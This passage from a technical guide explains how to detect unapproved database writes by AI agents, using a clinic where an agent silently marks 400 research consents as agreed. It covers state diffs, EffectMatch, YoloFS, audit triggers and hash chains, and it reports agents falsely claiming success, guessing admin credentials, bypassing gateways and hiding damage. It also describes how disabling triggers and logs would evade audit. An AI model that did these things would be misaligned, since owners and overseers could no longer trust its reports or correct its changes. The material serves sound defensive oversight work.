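Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) use this rule to score agents in *Agent-Diff*. They built working copies of four office services: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project management and Google Calendar. Each copy keeps its data in PostgreSQL, and every run starts with a fresh set of tables holding the same data, so nobody else's changes can appear in the diff. The agent works by writing shell commands. A program copies the tables before and after the run and ignores the steps the agent took in between.

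Each task comes with assertions, which serve as its approved-change list. An assertion gives the type of change, the table, conditions on the fields and the expected number of rows. For the task "Create a new channel called 'rl-project'", one would look roughly like this:

```text
change:  added
table:   channels
where:   name = 'rl-project'
count:   1
```

Task authors can also name fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Every other change must match an assertion, or the task fails, so authors have to allow for ordinary side effects. In the copy of Slack, for example, creating a channel also adds its creator to the table of members.

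The score for a task with m assertions is

s = c × (number of assertions satisfied)

where c is 1 if the diff contains no unexplained change and 0 if it contains any. A model's overall score is the sum of s over all tasks divided by the sum of m. To pass a task, an agent needs c = 1 and every assertion satisfied.

In one calendar task, the model gpt-oss-120b planned to delete an old calendar but never did, then reported that everything was complete. It scored 87.5%, which is consistent with passing seven of eight assertions. If it had also moved one unrelated appointment, it would have scored zero.

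The benchmark has 224 tasks. Two language models drafted the requests, the starting data and the assertions around randomly chosen operations, sometimes from starting data a person had written. People then checked each task and made some requests vaguer. The shortest solution to a task takes 5.3 calls on average and 24 at most.

Pysklo and colleagues tested nine models, none of them among today's most capable. Without documentation for the services, DeepSeek V3.2 did best, with a score of 88.1 and 76% of tasks passed. Llama 4 Scout did worst, with a score of 38.0 and 29% of tasks passed. Relevant documentation raised the pass rate by 7 percentage points on average.

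These results don't separate side effects from unfinished work. DeepSeek V3.2 failed 24% of its runs, so side effects spoiled at most that share and possibly almost none. *Agent-Diff* also used a model to sort the transcripts into 31 types of error. No type covers unrequested changes to unrelated data, although one includes "adding unrequested embellishments". The useful part of *Agent-Diff* for the clinic is therefore its rule for catching side effects, because its results give little evidence of how often they happen.

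The comparison exposed false reports of success. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a hub (a shared collection of files) in Box and add eight files to it. It did neither and scored zero, but reported that it had done both and verified the result.

### Why checking the requested change is not enough

Comparing only what the task was supposed to change takes less work, but like an ordinary test, it misses any other changes.

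Zhang and colleagues showed this with four tasks from the public benchmark ToolSandbox, such as turning off the wifi and deleting a contact. They added a reminder that nobody had requested and ran each task three times. The benchmark's checks passed all 12 runs because each had reached its goal. A check that compared every state change with the approved changes rejected all 12.

Pysklo and colleagues make the same criticism of τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for shops and airlines, saying that it checks only the target state. Zhang and colleagues say it compares the final database with an annotated goal state. That comparison would reveal stray changes if the goal state described the whole database, so the criticism depends on how much of the database the goal state covers.

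### Row counts and digests

Copying and comparing every row is easy with 10,000 patients but takes a lot of storage and computation with a billion. An owner can store less, but will then learn less from the comparison.

A row count stores one number per table and, as noted earlier, misses the 400 consents. A count for each value is nearly as cheap and does much better:

```sql
SELECT research_consent, count(*) FROM consents GROUP BY research_consent;
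```

Before the session, the result includes 400 empty fields. Afterwards it includes none, and the count for "agreed" has risen by 400. Comparing the counts wouldn't identify which patients' records changed, and it would miss two errors that cancel out, such as one patient going from "agreed" to "refused" while another goes the other way.

A digest is a hash of the contents of several rows. One digest for the whole table shows whether anything in it changed. Digests of smaller blocks also show roughly where:

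```sql
SELECT (id - 1) / 100 AS block,
       sha256(convert_to(string_agg(c::text, E'\n' ORDER BY id), 'UTF8'))
FROM consents c
GROUP BY 1 ORDER BY 1;
```

If the identifiers run from 1 to 10,000, this produces 100 digests. When an agent alters one consent, one digest changes, and the clinic has only 100 rows to examine. But if the 400 empty consents are scattered at random, about 98 of the 100 blocks will contain at least one, so the clinic will have to compare nearly the whole table. Blocks help most when an agent has changed a few rows or a run of neighbouring ones.

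Digests save storage, but the database still has to read every row to calculate them. They also need consistent input. The text of a date depends on the session's settings, so the program must use the same settings every time. For the patients table, it must also leave out the new column, or every digest will change.

A clinic that keeps only digests will know that a block changed, but it needs a backup to find out which consents were empty and to restore the original data.

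### Marked rows

The clinic could also store a small sample of rows and compare only those. Kaya and colleagues marked every fiftieth record in their trials, which would be 200 rows in the clinic's consents table.

Suppose an agent alters k rows at random. Each has a 49 in 50 chance of being unmarked, so the chance that the agent alters at least one marked row is about

P = 1 − (49/50)ᵏ

| Rows altered | Chance of altering a marked row |
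|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 149 | 95% |
| 400 | 99.97% |

On these figures, the clinic would almost certainly catch the change to the 400 consents if the agent had chosen rows at random. But agents usually select rows that meet a condition, which in the clinic was an empty consent field. If all 200 marked rows have an answer in that field, the agent will alter none of them, so checking them won't reveal the change.

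This could easily happen, because a person who invents 200 fictional patients, or picks 200 tidy records as samples, will probably make sure that the forms are complete. Choosing rows by position is safer, because about 8 of the 200 would then have an empty field, but it can still select no rows that meet a rare condition. In the trials where agents deleted orders with negative totals to repair a report, none of the deleted orders was marked.

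The clinic should therefore mark rows that an agent might tidy up, such as those with gaps, duplicates, very old dates or impossible amounts. If it marks 20 of the 400 empty consents, an agent that fills all 400 is certain to alter a marked row. An agent that fills 10 at random has about a 40% chance of altering one. The agent should not be able to see the marks, or it could exclude those rows from its update.

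| Comparison | What the clinic stores for `consents` | Does it find the 400 changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Row count | One number | No |
| Count for each value | A few numbers per column | Yes, but not which patients |
| Digest of the table | One code | Yes, but only that something changed |
| Digests of 100 rows each | 100 codes | Yes, with the blocks affected |
| Marked rows | 200 rows | Only if a marked row had an empty field |
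| Full state diff | 10,000 rows | Yes, with each patient and old value |

The clinic could sensibly run a full diff on tables in the inventory of protected data and compare counts and digests for the other tables.

### Checking before the commit

A comparison after the session finds a false consent when a researcher may already have used it. EffectMatch, the program that Zhang and colleagues built, makes the comparison inside the transaction. As described earlier, A is the approved collection of changes and E is the observed one. For the invoice, with double braces to show that repeated items count,

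A = {{invoice 4711, status: pending → paid}}

E = A ⊎ {{insert a notification for 4711}}

where ⊎ joins two collections and keeps any repeats.

Comparing A with E is useful only if E is complete, meaning it includes every change the operation made within the area the program watches. A program can't establish this by counting the changes it recorded, because the count leaves out any it failed to record. EffectMatch instead relies on the check described earlier, that it can observe or block every route to a lasting change. If it can't do this for every route, it hasn't shown that E is complete.

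This leads to three verdicts:

- **Exact:** E is complete and equals A.
- **Diverged:** E is complete and differs from A.
- **Indeterminate:** nobody can establish that E is complete.

On PostgreSQL, the check works like this:

1. The application fixes A. EffectMatch ties it to the current state of the task and allows one use.
2. It reads the account's permissions and the database's configuration, and refuses to start if it finds a route it can neither observe nor block.
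3. It locks the tables it watches, opens a transaction and runs the agent's command without committing.
4. It makes any postponed triggers run immediately. Recording triggers on the watched tables then supply E, including writes that other triggers caused.
5. It compares E with A. If they differ, or if E may be incomplete, it rolls back.
6. If they match, it checks the permissions and the waiting result again, and then commits.
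7. It saves the decision, and any later job has to read this before it starts.

The database returns success for the invoice command, and the invoice appears as paid inside the transaction. But E contains the notification and A doesn't, so the verdict is "diverged" and EffectMatch rolls back both writes. The invoice stays pending, the notifications table stays empty, and the job that would have reconciled the payment doesn't start.

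Reviewing the command beforehand can't replace this check. Zhang and colleagues prepared 38 pairs of tasks that looked identical before execution, but one task in each pair was clean and the other had a hidden effect. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol to approve, refuse or escalate, and its answer was necessarily the same for both tasks in a pair. It approved 8 pairs and withheld approval from the other 30, so it blocked 30 clean tasks and would have let through 8 hidden effects. A better model would face the same trade-off, because nothing it could read distinguished the two tasks.

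The clinic can build a simpler version for its own database:

```sql
BEGIN;
LOCK TABLE patients, consents IN SHARE ROW EXCLUSIVE MODE;
-- the program reads both tables and keeps the copies itself
-- it runs the agent's statements, but refuses COMMIT and ROLLBACK
SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE;
-- it compares the tables and the schema with the approved-change list
COMMIT;   -- only if everything matches; otherwise ROLLBACK
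```

The program has to hold the connection itself, because other connections can't see uncommitted changes and an agent that could send its own COMMIT would make its work permanent before the comparison. A rollback also discards the approved language column, so someone has to run the task again. Like the approval check, this version wouldn't work for the clinic's task on MySQL.

Such a version is less thorough than EffectMatch, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary check inside the transaction can also reject the extra write if it has the same approved target and access to every change.

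### How EffectMatch performed

The most informative test used 12 tasks from STATE-Bench, a public benchmark that simulates shopping, customer support and travel. Before running anything, the researchers worked out A for each task from the request, the starting data and the business rules. They then introduced four faults: leaving out a write, repeating a write, altering a value and changing an extra field.

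Repeating a write did harm in only three of the twelve tasks; in the other nine, the result was the same as if the write had happened once. That leaves 39 combinations of task and fault with a wrong result. Each ran three times, and EffectMatch rejected all 117 runs. It accepted all 36 runs without a fault and all 27 in which the repeated write made no difference.

On the same tasks, the error-based workflow, which rolls back whenever a tool reports an error, accepted all nine harmful repetitions and rejected 12 harmless ones. Judging the result instead of the error messages accepted fewer harmful repetitions and rejected fewer harmless ones.

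A broader test covered 206 tasks from the same benchmark, with three runs of each version. It had no independently written approvals, so it used the result of an earlier clean run as A.

| Version of the task | Runs with a wrong result | Wrong results saved without a check | Saved by the error-based workflow | Saved by EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One write left out | 354 of 618 | 354 | 138 | 0 |
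| One write repeated | 138 of 618 | 138 | 138 | 0 |

EffectMatch also preserved the correct result in all 618 clean runs. The error-based workflow lost the correct result in 21 of those runs because the agent's recorded steps included an error it had recovered from.

The perfect scores are less remarkable than they look, because a program that has the right answer and can read the whole result should detect when the two differ. The runs also replayed fixed commands, so repeating them three times adds little evidence. The tests do show that the comparison can work without rejecting correct results, an error that would soon lead staff to turn it off.

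In 108 sessions with live agents, half of them under EffectMatch, every agent reached the approved result, so the sessions tested whether EffectMatch interferes with agents, not whether it catches their own mistakes. It initially interfered in three sessions, when an agent finished normally but nothing started the final check. The researchers fixed this and reran the three sessions successfully.

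They also removed parts of the program one at a time. The complete program stopped every fault in the table below.

| Missing part | Fault | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of A with E | 27 wrong results in databases and 117 in business tasks | All 144 became permanent |
| Complete observation | An extra write missing from E | It became permanent in 20 of 20 runs |
| Check on who supplied A | A matching target from an untrusted source | The program accepted it in 20 of 20 runs |
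| One-use approval | A second attempt with the same approval | The effect happened twice in 20 of 20 runs |
| Link between approval and checked result | An invoice checked as "paid", then swapped for one marked "cancelled" | "Cancelled" became permanent in 20 of 20 runs |
| Saved decision | A mismatch that later jobs needed to know about | Dependent work started in 20 of 20 runs |
| Final check of permissions | A new permission granted after the first check | The program committed in 20 of 20 runs |

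The clinic's simpler version could have a problem like the swapped invoice. If the program lets the agent send another statement after the comparison but before the commit, the comparison no longer applies.

### The restricted set-up it needs

EffectMatch's claim of completeness on PostgreSQL holds only if someone has registered the database's tables, triggers, functions and permissions in advance and added recording triggers to the tables. The program rejects unregistered functions, unsupported extensions and connections to foreign databases. Restrictions outside PostgreSQL must block network access, and administrators must not change roles or functions while an operation is running.

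The registration has to include tables that the task should not change. In the PostgreSQL tests, the program monitored 11 to 13 tables per task. One hidden trigger changed a table of music genres during a customer import, and the program detected the change only because that table was registered.

The method so far suits few kinds of database work. Zhang and colleagues took their PostgreSQL tasks from MCPMark, another public benchmark, and implemented 3 of the 21 tasks they inventoried. Of the other 18, five asked for functions, triggers or access policies, and ten needed further support for things such as set-up or the order of operations. For the three tasks they ran, they approved and carried out the schema set-up separately, outside the transaction that the program checked. The clinic's task adds a column, so it would also need the frozen-schema test.

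The check was fast enough at this scale. On 18 business tasks, it typically added about a millisecond. For a PostgreSQL operation with five changes, examining the permissions and configuration raised the median time from 13 to 29 milliseconds. Reading a table of several hundred million rows before and after each operation would take far longer. The owner of such a table would have to rely on the recorded writes alone or limit the full comparison to protected rows.

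### YoloFS, the same idea for files

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent sees its edits as if they had taken effect. At the end of the session, the user gets a list of the files that the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed. The user then commits or discards the changes, which the agent can't commit itself.

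YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. If a build script has quietly edited the user's settings, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try something else. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but they remained in the staging area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and needed less input from the user.

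The 8 corrections suggest that some silent changes happen because the agent never sees the full effect of its commands. A database program could also return the state diff to the agent before the final comparison. The clinic's agent would probably not correct itself, because it chose to fill in the consents and the diff would give it no new information.

YoloFS has no approved outcome written in advance, so the user has to recognise an unauthorised change while reading the list, which is harder when the change is one line among hundreds. The list would also show that a small database on the user's computer had changed, but not which patients' records, because a filesystem treats the database as one file or a few files. If the database runs on another machine, its changes would not appear at all.

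### Who writes the approved outcome

*Agent-Diff* and EffectMatch assume that somebody can state the right result before the agent starts. This is easier in benchmarks than in real work. A clean run already existed for the 206 business tasks, but the clinic has none because nobody has added this column before.

For the 12 tasks with independent approvals, Zhang and colleagues wrote the specifications and calculations by hand and chose requests that left no open questions. One of the three database tasks still contained a contradiction. Its detailed instructions were to add two employees and delete one, which left nine, but its last sentence gave the total as ten. The researchers followed the detailed instructions, so a program that checked for ten employees would have rejected correct work.

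The opposite danger is that A already includes the 400 consents. More thorough observation wouldn't catch this, because E is already correct, so EffectMatch also checks who supplied A.

### Changes by other people

*Agent-Diff* gives each run its own tables, but the clinic's receptionists work in the same tables as the agent, at the same time. If one of them registers a patient during the session, the diff will contain a row that the agent didn't write. The check will raise the kind of false alarm that staff learn to ignore.

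EffectMatch avoids this by locking every table it watches from before the first reading until the commit or rollback. In the clinic's version, the lock lets receptionists read the patients and consents tables but makes them wait to save changes. Once the agent adds the language column, PostgreSQL takes a stronger lock, and nobody else can read the patients table until the transaction ends. The comparison must therefore run automatically and finish within seconds, without waiting for the privacy officer to review it.

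For longer tasks, the agent can work on a recent copy of the database. The clinic compares the copy before and after the agent's work and has the owners review the result. It then applies the same statements to the live database in a short transaction, with another before-and-after comparison because the live data may have changed since the clinic made the copy.

If neither is practical, the clinic needs a record of who made each write to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. The record also captures changes that are undone within the session. If an agent sets a consent field to "agreed" and later clears it, a before-and-after comparison won't show the change, but a report that ran in between may have used the false value.

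### Effects that no rollback can undo

A rollback restores rows, but it can't undo a text message or a payment that has already been sent. Even inside PostgreSQL, it doesn't reset the counters that generate new identifiers, so a rolled-back insert can leave a gap in the numbering.

Zhang and colleagues handle outside services differently depending on how much the program controls. If all requests must pass through the program, it can write the request itself from A, so the agent cannot add an extra field. It also attaches a key that lets the service recognise a repeated request. If the program has less control, it can only restrict what it sends and read the result afterwards.

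In a test of reading back the result on GitHub, a site for sharing code, a program changed an issue and then fetched its title, text, status, labels and assignees. In 40 runs, someone else had changed the title, and the program noticed every time and stopped the dependent work. It didn't undo the edit, and it couldn't tell from the fetched fields who had made it.

A lost reply is even harder to handle, because a payment that gets no reply may or may not have gone through. The verdict is indeterminate, and trying again could pay the supplier twice, so EffectMatch stops and leaves the question to a person. It also stops when a process crashes after saving the data but before saving the decision. In all 90 test runs of this kind of crash, the data was correct, but the next job still waited for a person to resolve the case.

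In the clinic, it is safest to keep such effects out of the agent's task. The agent can add reminders to a table, and a separate program can send them after the comparison has passed. Until then, the clinic can delete any reminder from the table.

### A wrong value in a permitted place

A comparison can pass with a wrong value if A isn't specific enough, as with the invoice marked "void". In one support task, a customer was due a refund of 35, and the researchers changed it to 36 in the agent's result. EffectMatch rejected the result because A included the amount.

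For one of the database tasks, which imported 200 customers, the researchers calculated all 200 rows in advance so that they could catch even a misspelt name. *Agent-Diff* lets whoever writes the check require either an exact value or only a piece of text that the field must contain.

Exact values don't help if they are wrong. If the developer mistypes patient 88's new phone number in the approved-change list and the agent copies it faithfully, A and E will agree, so the state diff can't reveal the error. An independent source, such as the form the patient filled in, might reveal it.

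For some fields, nobody can specify the value in advance. If the clinic asks an agent to summarise a doctor's letter, the list can allow one new note in one patient's record and forbid everything else. The comparison will then catch a note in the wrong record or a change to the patient's allergies. It can't detect a summary that leaves out a drug reaction, so someone with medical training has to check the note against the letter.

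## Auditing every write

A write audit can show who made each of the 400 consent changes, which a before-and-after comparison can't. It also records a change that somebody later reverses.

### What an entry must hold

The entry for one of the 400 consents might look like this:

```text
entry        52107
time         2026-10-05 14:32:07.418
login        agent_s118
agent        coding agent 3
acting for   the developer
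session      118
task         add preferred language to patient records
approval     17
transaction  904412
statement    UPDATE consents SET research_consent = 'agreed'
               WHERE research_consent IS NULL
row          consents, patient 2291
old value    (empty)
new value    agreed
```

The other 399 entries differ only in the entry number, the patient and a few thousandths of a second.

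The clinic needs the old value to restore the gap. The statement shows that the agent made one bulk update rather than considering 400 patients separately. The approval field names the approval the session was working under, even if that approval doesn't cover the change. Approval 17 covers only the language column.

Current guidance for agents requires less than this. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops internet standards, and its draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) lists the minimum contents of an audit record. These include the agent's identifier, the person or system it acts for, the resource, the requested action, the decision to allow or refuse it, and the time. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the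 successor's minimum fields omit the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. In a database, those details are the row and its values. A log that met only the minimum could record that the agent updated the consents table without showing which patients it affected.

The log should also include refused requests. Kaya and colleagues built one task around a planted administrator's password. Agents never found the password in 288 trials, but in 127 of them they guessed at administrator identities. The databases refused every guess, so no data changed, but an owner would still want to know that an agent had tried.

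### Giving each agent its own identity

A database recognises only the login, so the clinic has to make the login meaningful. A program outside the agent's control can create one for each session and record what it is for:

```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_s118 LOGIN PASSWORD '...'
  VALID UNTIL '2026-10-05 18:00';

INSERT INTO audit.sessions (login, agent, acting_for, task, approval)
VALUES ('agent_s118', 'coding agent 3', 'the developer',
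        'add preferred language to patient records', 17);
```

Anyone reading the log can then find the agent's task by looking up the login in the sessions table, which the agent can't edit. Having the agent record its task in a session setting would be simpler but less reliable, because the agent could put anything there. In PostgreSQL, VALID UNTIL only makes the password expire, so the program must also close the connection and disable the login when the task ends.

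This agrees with the IETF draft, in which each agent has exactly one identifier and a credential that expires. Kasselman and colleagues advise against fixed API keys for agents because such keys usually last a long time and don't show who is using them. The token that the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file was this kind of credential.

When an agent and a person share an account, it may be impossible to tell which of them took an action. In an invented case that Zhao uses for teaching, a mail server recorded four emails sent from an agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Reading the log more carefully cannot establish which of these happened.

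The login doesn't show who asked for the change, either. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a program that sits between users and an agent and requires a cryptographic signature on each user's message. The program accepts a message only once and, by default, only within 300 seconds of its timestamp. Every tool call must carry the number of the latest verified message. This ties the call to a person but doesn't show that the person requested it in that message.

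The clinic can catch an agent that logs in with an administrator's password by letting administrators log in only from certain machines and recording the network address of every connection. An administrator's login from the machine that runs the agent would then stand out.

### Four ways to collect the entries

The clinic can collect entries from triggers on its tables, the server's statement log, the stream of changes the database already writes for its own use, or tables that keep earlier versions of each row.

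| Method | What it records | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers on tables | Old and new values of each changed row, with the login and statement | Reads, refused or rolled-back statements, and anything done while the trigger is off | An extra write for every changed row |
| Server's statement log | The text of each statement, the login, and refusals | Old values and, usually, which rows changed | Large files that can contain patient data |
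| Change stream | Every committed change to a row | In PostgreSQL, the login, the statement and schema changes | A second program that must keep up |
| Versioned tables | Every earlier version of a row and when it applied | Who made the change and why | Storage for all the versions |

A trigger gives the most complete entry. In PostgreSQL, this one would supply most of the fields shown above:

```sql
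CREATE FUNCTION audit.record_change() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql SECURITY DEFINER SET search_path = '' AS $$
BEGIN
  INSERT INTO audit.entries (at, login, transaction, statement,
                             object, old_row, new_row)
  VALUES (clock_timestamp(), session_user, pg_current_xact_id(),
          current_query(), TG_TABLE_NAME, to_jsonb(OLD), to_jsonb(NEW));
  RETURN NULL;
END $$;

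CREATE TRIGGER record_change
  AFTER INSERT OR UPDATE OR DELETE ON consents
  FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION audit.record_change();
```

`SECURITY DEFINER` makes the function run with its owner's permissions, so it can write to an audit table that the agent's account can't access. Because the function runs as its owner, `current_user` would always return the owner, so the function records `session_user`, the account that logged in.

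The trigger also records changes made by other triggers and, in PostgreSQL, by cascades. It doesn't run when TRUNCATE empties the table, which needs a separate trigger. It also doesn't run while disabled, and any account that owns the table can disable it. When the agent creates the reminder table, the 10,000 copied rows produce no entries because the new table has no trigger.

PostgreSQL's statement log covers some of these gaps. With the setting `log_statement = 'mod'`, the server logs schema changes and direct writes, including TRUNCATE. For the consents, the log would hold only the text of the update, which nobody could use to identify the 400 patients afterwards. It also omits writes made inside a trigger, and a logged statement may have been rolled back later. The pgAudit extension can add statements that run inside functions, but it doesn't record old values either.

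Databases also keep a transaction log for crash recovery, and another program can read the row changes from it. PostgreSQL calls this logical decoding. By default, the stream contains the new version of an updated row but only enough of the old one to identify it, so the clinic would see "agreed" but not the gap it replaced. Setting the table's replica identity to FULL adds the old values. If the program reading the stream stops, the server keeps the unread part, which can fill the disk.

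The equivalent in MySQL and MariaDB is the binary log. According to Kaya and colleagues, it is on by default in MySQL and off in MariaDB. In their experiment, they turned logging off while they loaded the data and deleted the old logs before each trial. They had good experimental reasons, but an agent with a superuser account could just as easily do the same.

MariaDB and SQL Server offer versioned tables, which save the old row whenever somebody changes or deletes it. The clinic could query the consents table as it stood at noon and restore the 400 gaps. PostgreSQL 18 has no built-in equivalent. The saved versions don't record which account made the change, so versioned tables help more with repair than with finding out who was responsible.

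For the clinic, the statement log and triggers on the protected tables together provide most of what an investigator needs. The change stream is worth adding as a second record of the same writes if another server can receive it.

### Making tampering visible

The first precaution is to make the audit table append-only, so that accounts can add entries through the trigger but can't change or delete them. This prevents the agent's account from editing the entries, but the table's owner and superusers still can.

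A hash chain makes such edits visible. Each entry gets a code calculated from its own contents and the code of the previous entry:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

SHA-256 codes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a simpler version in which the patient number stands for the whole entry. Each code is the last three digits of the number you get by multiplying the previous code by 7 and then adding the patient number. For the first entry, the previous code is 0.

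| Entry | Patient | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2291 | 7 × 0 + 2291 = 2291 | 291 |
| 2 | 2305 | 7 × 291 + 2305 = 4342 | 342 |
| 3 | 2318 | 7 × 342 + 2318 = 4712 | 712 |

If somebody deletes entry 2, anyone who checks the chain will calculate the code of entry 3 from 291, which gives 7 × 291 + 2318 = 4355, or 355. The stored code is 712, so something is wrong.

The toy version is easy to fool, because changing patient 2305 to 3305 leaves the code at 342. With SHA-256, nobody can find such a match in practice. But as Kodathala acknowledges, someone with enough access can still rewrite an entire chain unnoticed unless its latest code is also stored elsewhere. In the toy version, for example, a person who deletes entry 2 can also replace 712 with 355, and the shortened chain will pass every check.

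If the clinic had copied 712 to another system, the rewritten chain would not match the copy. The copy must be stored where neither the agent nor the database's administrator can alter it, such as write-once storage under a different account. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing records of agents' work, adds a timestamp from an outside service, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) builds on designs that periodically commit to a blockchain. Neither method is new in principle, and *NovaFabric* traces linked hashes to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents.

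If the clinic copies the latest code only once an hour, somebody could rewrite up to an hour of entries without being detected. The copied code shows only that the log has changed, so the clinic also needs a full copy of the entries to recover what it lost. A sensible setup has a separate program send every entry to the second system and raise an alarm if nothing arrives for several minutes.

The log contains protected data, because it holds the old and new values. A patient may have the right to have her data erased, but deleting her entries would break the chain. Kodathala's program encrypts the contents and, when a person's data must be erased, clears the encrypted part but keeps the entry. To do this, the clinic must calculate the chain from a hash of the encrypted contents and keep that hash in the entry. A hash of the plain value could reveal it, since a consent has only a few possible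 values and anyone could try them all.

### Writes that never reached the log

A hash chain protects log entries after they are written, but it can't detect entries that were false or incomplete from the start. In *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), researchers made an agent's harness falsify its own log while it was running. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The log's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but comparing the log with a second one kept outside the harness exposed every falsification.

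Zhao gives a short proof that no improvement to the chain would help. The proof compares two days in the clinic. On the first, the agent makes two approved changes and logs both. On the second, it makes and logs the same two changes, but also makes an unapproved change that it doesn't log. The logs are identical, so any method that uses only the log must give the same result for both days. If the result is that every change was approved, it is wrong for the second day.

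An unlogged write can happen without tampering. Kodathala tested two agent programs with a gateway that checked and logged tool calls. When the programs' own tools for files, commands and web access stayed on, the model used them for the sensitive action and bypassed the gateway.

The clinic can look for unlogged writes by combining the log with the state diff. It takes the copy of the consents table from before the session, applies the logged changes in order and compares the result with the live table. If an agent had disabled the trigger before altering the consents, the log would contain none of the 400 changes in the live table. In EffectMatch, Zhang and colleagues similarly check the before-and-after difference against the writes that their triggers recorded for some database tasks.

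This comparison fails if the agent turns the trigger off, changes a value, restores the original value and turns the trigger on again. The statement log and the change stream could still contain both changes. An agent with a superuser account could disable the trigger, the log and the stream, which is another reason not to give it such an account.

### Matching entries to approvals

The review should run after every agent session, and reviewers need to agree on its rule in advance. For the clinic, the rule could be that every change to an object in the inventory must have a single approval that existed before the write, was valid when the write happened, and covers the object, the operation and the number of rows. For protected columns, the approval must also cover the new value.

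A program applies the rule to each entry and groups what remains by session and statement:

```text
matched    ALTER TABLE patients ADD COLUMN ...         1   approval 17
UNMATCHED  UPDATE consents SET research_consent ...  400   session 118
UNMATCHED  ALTER TABLE consents ... SET NOT NULL       1   session 118
UNMATCHED  CREATE TABLE reminders AS ...               1   session 118
UNMATCHED  GRANT ALL ON reminders ...                  1   session 118
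```

The program should group entries by object, because a reviewer would soon stop reading 400 separate lines. Each list should go to the object's owner, so the privacy officer receives the consents and the practice manager receives the reminder table. The program should also list approvals with no matching entry, since the agent may not have done the work or may have done it without leaving a record.

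Receptionists change consents all day, and nobody approves each one. The clinic can give the application's account a standing approval, but an agent's changes through that account will then match it too. Limiting the number of rows the approval covers helps, because a receptionist rarely changes more than one consent in a transaction, and a transaction that changes 400 would remain unmatched.

A reply in a chat window should not count as an approval. In Zhao's invented case, an agent emails a document to an outside address after a user confirms the action in the agent's own interface, but the server that issues approvals has no record of an approval. The confirmation shows only that somebody using that account clicked a button. The IETF draft requires any such confirmation to be linked to an approval issued by a separate server. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized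 AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record for each action an agent takes with authorisation. It is an individual proposal with no official standing, and Munoz works for a company in this field.

Missing records need different treatment from missing approvals. If the clinic has lost an hour of its approvals table, an unmatched entry from that hour may have been approved. Zhao recommends calling such a case undecidable, naming the lost record and reporting the loss as a separate fault. If the approvals are complete, one unmatched entry is enough to show that the agent exceeded its authority. To show that it never did, the clinic must also establish that every write was logged.

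### Reconstructing what happened

Suppose the nightly schema test fails because the consent field has become mandatory. The clinic should first disable the agent's login and save copies of the logs, the approvals and the affected tables. Repairing the consents before making these copies would overwrite data the investigation may need.

The investigator then finds the entry for the mandatory field and lists everything else from the same session in order:

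```text
14:31:50  agent_s118 connects
14:31:58  adds preferred_language to patients        approval 17
14:32:07  changes 400 consents from empty to agreed  no approval
14:32:09  makes research_consent mandatory           no approval
14:32:31  copies 10,000 names and numbers            no approval
14:32:31  opens the copy to every account            no approval
14:33:02  disconnects
```

The test that raised the alarm had found only the mandatory field and the reminder table. The sequence of writes connects them to the 400 consents and explains why the database accepted the new rule.

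The investigator should also search for other logins from the same machine at about the same time, in case the agent switched accounts. The investigator should then find out what used the false values. If a research report ran at 15:00, its list of patients may be wrong even though the report changed no data. The investigator also has to find out whether anyone read the reminder table, which requires another source because a log of writes doesn't record reads.

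This sequence doesn't show why the agent changed the consents. There are no database changes in the nine seconds between the new column and the update. The investigator has to read the agent's transcript to find the reason, and it would show that a test failed in between.

### The transcript as a lead

A transcript is useful for deciding where to look. When Dai and colleagues gave three models the records of coding agents' runs, the models correctly named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs. When given only the final code, they did so in at most 17%.

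An auditor can't verify a transcript from the transcript alone, because the harness that ran the agent also wrote it. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Language models made that finding by reading the source code, and the human check of the audit didn't cover this question. Dai and colleagues found more direct evidence of gaps in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, which left some of the model's tool calls out of its saved records in 19 of 28 runs, although nobody had tampered with it. The harness had rejected replies that contained several calls at once, and it recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

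Mechanical comparison with the outside log detected alterations more reliably than careful reading did. The researchers altered one passage in each of 115 records. One model recognised 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the untouched ones. Another recognised 85% but wrongly suspected 42%. Human readers, judging by majority in groups of three, recognised 37%. In a later set of runs, the mechanical comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm about altered or invented text in 84 clean records. These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the method depends on an outside log that the harness can't reach.

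In the clinic, the database's log can serve as that outside record, provided the agent has no control over it. The investigator looks for writes that appear in the log but not in the transcript, and the reverse. A write that appears only in the transcript may have failed, gone through another account or never happened.

Agents in the experiments often left damage out of their final reports, so an agent's final report deserves no more trust than its transcript. The same is true of an explanation that somebody asks for later, such as the PocketOS agent's. If an agent says "I changed the consents to make the test pass", the investigator can check when the test ran and when the update happened.

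### What the law requires

Three sets of rules are likely to matter to a clinic like this one, and they differ in how much they say about alteration.

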